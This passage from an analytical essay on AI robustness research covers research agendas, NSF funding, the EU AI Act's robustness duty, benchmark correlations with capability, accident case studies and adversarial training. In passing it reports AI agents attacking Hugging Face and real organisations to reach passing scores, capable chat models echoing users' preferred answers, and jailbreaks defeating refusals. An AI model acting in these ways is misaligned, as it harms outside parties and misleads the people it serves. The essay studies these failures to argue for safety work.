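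The first premise is empirical and well supported. Uber did not want to kill a pedestrian, and Anthropic did not want its models to attack real companies. The second combines the mathematical fact that a held-out test bounds a model's error only under p0 with the observation that p* usually differs from p0. The third is empirical but has uneven evidence. Silent failures are well documented and some accidents have killed people, while irreversible damage to a whole society remains hypothetical.

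The fourth premise is also empirical, and most of the disagreement is about it. Someone who accepts the first three could instead conclude that nobody should use AI where the stakes are high, or that companies should supervise it better. The argument's conclusion also depends on a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argue that safety work should start early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They also give the example of the internet, whose designers did not have security in mind and whose defences are still complex and incomplete after decades of patches. They add that safety methods need years of scrutiny, since even a peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem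 stood for years before anyone found the flaw. This evidence comes from outside machine learning, and it may apply less to models because developers can retrain them late in a project. But retraining is less help once a hospital or an army has organised its work around the model.

### Research agendas, funding and law

Hendrycks and colleagues divide safety research into four areas. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks, and monitoring means detecting hazards, including a model's own unreliable outputs. These correspond closely to the demands in *Concrete Problems* (2016) that a system perform reasonably under shift and detect when it is performing badly. The other two areas are alignment, which is about building models that pursue human values, and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

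The robustness agenda in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" focuses on rare events with large consequences. Even a stop sign has many unusual forms. It may be tilted or partly hidden, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The paper argues that human performance is too low a standard, because the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 showed that groups of people also cope badly with rare events. It calls for tests with extreme shifts, simulated data on events too rare to record, and models that adapt to change after release.

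Arnold and Toner made a similar case to American policymakers in the same year. They wrote that government and industry spent billions of dollars a year on AI research but almost none of it on safety. They recommended funding safety research and pointed out that public money had helped develop the sensors in modern airbags. Their other three recommendations were to share information about accidents and near misses, to develop standards and a national platform for testing AI systems, and to cooperate with other countries.

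Some of the money came two years later, from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and another grant-maker, Good Ventures. NSF gave the second premise as a reason for the programme, stating that a fixed test set provides "only limited assurance" in unprecedented conditions. It also asked for protection against "silent failures", which include unjustified confidence on out-of-distribution inputs.

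NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, several of them directly about distribution shift. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, planned to study power systems during rare or unexpected events. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked on detecting out-of-distribution data, and a team at the University of Virginia worked on finding rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

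The European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article also suggests backups and fail-safe plans, and it requires developers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.

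The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the latter change as a one-year delay.

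Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of advanced AI also includes robustness, but for a different purpose. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes a model makes unknowingly because they expect few of them to be severe. They include "robust training" among their methods for building an aligned model because they are concerned that a model might pursue the wrong goal in a new situation.

### Making a bad goal more reliable

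A system with a harmful goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more reliable. Suppose an agent's plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If unfamiliar conditions make each step fail 20% of the time, the plan works about 11% of the time. Better robustness that cuts each step's failure rate to 1% would raise the plan's success rate to about 90%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and coping better with unfamiliar computers would only have helped them.

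This objection is sound for research that improves only a system's skills, but robustness research can also try to make the intended goal carry over to new conditions. NSF's list of silent failures includes "competently achieving unintended objectives". Hendrycks and colleagues ask robustness researchers to study "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels corrected such an error.

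That remedy worked because the reward in CoinRun was correct. If the developer specified the wrong objective, making the system pursue it more consistently does not help. Robustness might help in a different way when developers train an agent with a second model that scores its actions. An agent that searches for high scores will tend to find the scoring model's mistakes, and a more robust scoring model gives it fewer to exploit. But the scoring model still needs to represent what people want, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues treat alignment as a separate problem.

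### Whether companies would do the work anyway

A self-driving car that fails in the rain is a poor product, so its maker already has a reason to fix it. Public money spent on the same problem might add little. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) report in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the European Commission, in its assessment of the law, accepted that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works". The Commission still wanted a legal requirement, so that substandard companies would have to improve.

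In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the related claim that many safety tests mostly measure general ability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety. Hendrycks is also the last author, so he is partly re-examining his own earlier agenda.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put every test on the same scale and found the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models, which captured about 71% of the variation. This sum is a model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each safety test and the capability score, which compares the models' rankings on the two measures. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. For image models, they used ordinary ImageNet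 accuracy as the capability score.

| Safety test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Classifying difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Judging pairs of sentences selected because they fooled earlier models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Language tasks with typing errors, rewording and other changes (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Calibration error on exam questions | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
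| Resisting jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Resisting tiny pixel changes chosen by an attacker | −41.8% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

The objection therefore holds for part of the field. Better general models also do better on difficult photographs and altered sentences, and companies have strong reasons to build such models. Calibration and resistance to attack do not improve in the same way. NSF's programme had already made a similar distinction by excluding proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of accuracy on standard tasks.

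The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Ren and colleagues also scored calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, although calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They explain this by splitting the score into two terms:

Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

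Here c is the model's confidence, a is how often it is right at that confidence, and E is the average over cases. The first term measures calibration, and the second falls as a model becomes very accurate. A perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.09 if it is always 90% confident and about 0.01 if it is always 99% confident. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on calibration when only accuracy had improved.

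General progress may not be enough even when accuracy on ordinary tests correlates highly with accuracy under shift. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on an ordinary test and 40%, 50% and 55% under shift. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but the best model is still wrong on 45% of the shifted cases.

The results have other limits. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest of them, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on ordinary test questions, so the figure is weak evidence of calibration under shift. Many of the image models in the pixel test were copies of one network trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Such training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, which may explain some of the negative correlation. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as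 training methods change. Tests from 2026 do not repeat their analysis, but GPT-5.2 lost accuracy on altered programs, so a high ordinary score still does not guarantee robustness.

Companies may also underinvest when a failure would cost other people more than it costs them. For example, a hypothetical failure might have a 5% chance of happening each year and cause $10 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. A company worth $1 billion cannot lose more than its whole value, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $100 million a year to prevent the failure, even though society would save five times that amount.

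Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point without numbers. They expect market incentives to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for events outside anyone's experience. Like Arnold and Toner, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of competition pushing a company to take shortcuts. The case for public funding is therefore stronger for research on rare disasters than for research on everyday errors.

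### Whether larger models will solve the problem

Bigger models trained on more data have usually been more accurate under shift, so robustness might not need separate research. Ren and colleagues partly agree, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will probably solve.

In Ren and colleagues' data, some problems were worse in more capable models. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat back the answer a user preferred, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and resistance to this tendency. A user with a mistaken belief would then have it confirmed instead of corrected. Jailbreak resistance was also slightly lower in more capable models, though the researchers count correlations this weak as low.

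In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that huge amounts of driving data had not made cars robust to unusual situations on the road. After five years of progress, that is a poor guide to current models, so it is now weak evidence that larger ones will not solve the problem. Other reasons not to rely on larger models do not depend on the technology of a particular year. Even if larger models eventually solve the problem, companies may give high-stakes work to existing models before then. Old models can also stay in service long after better ones exist. Arnold and Toner point out that airlines, stock exchanges and government agencies still relied on COBOL, a programming language first used in 1960, and they expect some machine learning models of 2020 to last for decades too.

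Larger models weaken the case for research that aims only to raise average accuracy on mildly unusual inputs, but they are less able to replace research on confident errors, wrong goals and deliberate attacks.

### Organisational and legal remedies

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare three of the problems from the 2016 paper with real cases. They conclude that official accounts rarely give a technical malfunction as the cause. They argue that the causes lie in how companies, users and others deal with the technology, and that research focused on what the developer controls will miss them.

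One of their cases is the Tempe crash, where they stress how rarely Uber's managers checked on drivers. Another is the death of a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. His car was driving itself on Autopilot and did not detect that it was about to hit a truck, so it neither warned him nor braked. The driver could have taken over at any time. The NTSB listed overreliance on automation among the main causes, and found that Tesla's way of checking the driver's contact with the steering wheel did not ensure that he was paying attention.

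Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where they should have expected failures, without adequate protection for when those failures came. This fits the evidence from Tempe, where better supervision might have prevented the death without any advance in machine learning. Anthropic's first changes after its models broke into real organisations were also largely safeguards of this kind, including outside checks that a test environment is sealed.

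Raji and Dobbe's medical case is harder to interpret. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and published studies instead. Raji and Dobbe write that when a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer in 2018, Watson did not change its recommendations, because only four of the patients in the drug's results had lung cancer. They link this to the end of the project, but one of their sources had reported the hospital's break with IBM in 2017. The example still shows concept shift, in which the right treatment for the same patient changes. A hospital could set up a procedure for updating the system, or researchers could find ways for a model to learn from very few cases.

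A few selected cases cannot show how often accidents have organisational causes. Raji and Dobbe also left out two of the problems from 2016, including distribution shift. An official finding about supervision does not rule out a technical failure, since a car that had recognised the truck or the pedestrian in time might have braked. Their argument shows that accidents can often be prevented without better models, but not that better models would fail to prevent them.

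Organisational remedies also have limits. A human supervisor is little use if the system acts faster than a person can respond, or if nobody can tell that its output is wrong. Arnold and Toner want more research, but most of their recommendations concern information sharing, standards and cooperation, which suggests that supporters need not choose between research and organisational remedies.

Legal robustness standards depend on research. Nolte and colleagues explain that regulators must consider a system's purpose and the state of the art when deciding how robust it should be, so better methods can raise the legal standard. The AI Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, without defining consistency or specifying how to measure it. Someone has to develop those measurements, and a company that can choose its own accuracy measure may choose one that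 makes its system look more robust. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that regulators can set stricter and more practical standards if researchers have already found workable solutions.

The AI Act regulates whole systems, including sensors, databases and user interfaces, whereas most robustness research studies a model by itself. A company could use the best available training method and still fail to comply because its system has no backup for a broken sensor.

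### Defence against accidents and misuse

Accidents and misuse differ in intent, but the same weakness can lead to both. Arnold and Toner describe a fictional case in which the US Air Force uses image recognition to find enemy vehicles. Insurgents steal the software's code, then create some patterns that make it classify a vehicle as an enemy and others that make it classify one as harmless. They paint the enemy patterns on school buses and the harmless ones on their own cars, and the resulting air strikes kill 140 children. The insurgents caused the error deliberately, but an innocent paint scheme could in principle cause it too.

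Protection against an attacker can therefore also prevent accidents. In adversarial training, S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to an input x, and ℓ is the loss. For any random way of choosing a change from S,

average of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)

because an average cannot exceed the maximum. If a model can read a stop sign after the worst possible change to three small patches of it, it can also read one with mud on three patches of that size. It may still fail in fog, which changes the whole image and so lies outside S. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that researchers can combine work on attacks with work on unusual events, but the evidence so far is mixed. Training image models against tiny pixel changes made one common kind of network less accurate on natural video.

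Monitoring also helps against both accidents and misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that warn operators of unfamiliar hazards and flag new forms of misuse. People who misuse a system have reason to try new methods because developers can block familiar ones more easily. However, a detector that works well against accidental shift may fail against someone who studies it and changes tactics to avoid it.

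In language models, robustness is directly linked to misuse. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may comply if a user rewords the request, because its safe behaviour has failed to generalise. More robust refusals keep dangerous help from people who want to cause harm. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models had much more knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so a failed refusal can do more damage as models improve.

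Research programmes and laws draw the boundary in different places.

| Source | Distribution shift | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Part of robustness | Part of robustness |
| Arnold and Toner | Part of robustness | Part of robustness |
| NSF | Included | Excluded |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness duty | Cybersecurity duty |

Nolte and colleagues criticise the AI Act for separating errors from attacks, because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both intentional and unintentional causes. The AI Act's wording also suggests a stricter standard for errors, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They think this may be because a company has more control over faults in its own system than over what outsiders do. A model that misreads a stop sign could therefore face a slightly lower standard if somebody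 put a sticker on the sign than if snow covered part of it.
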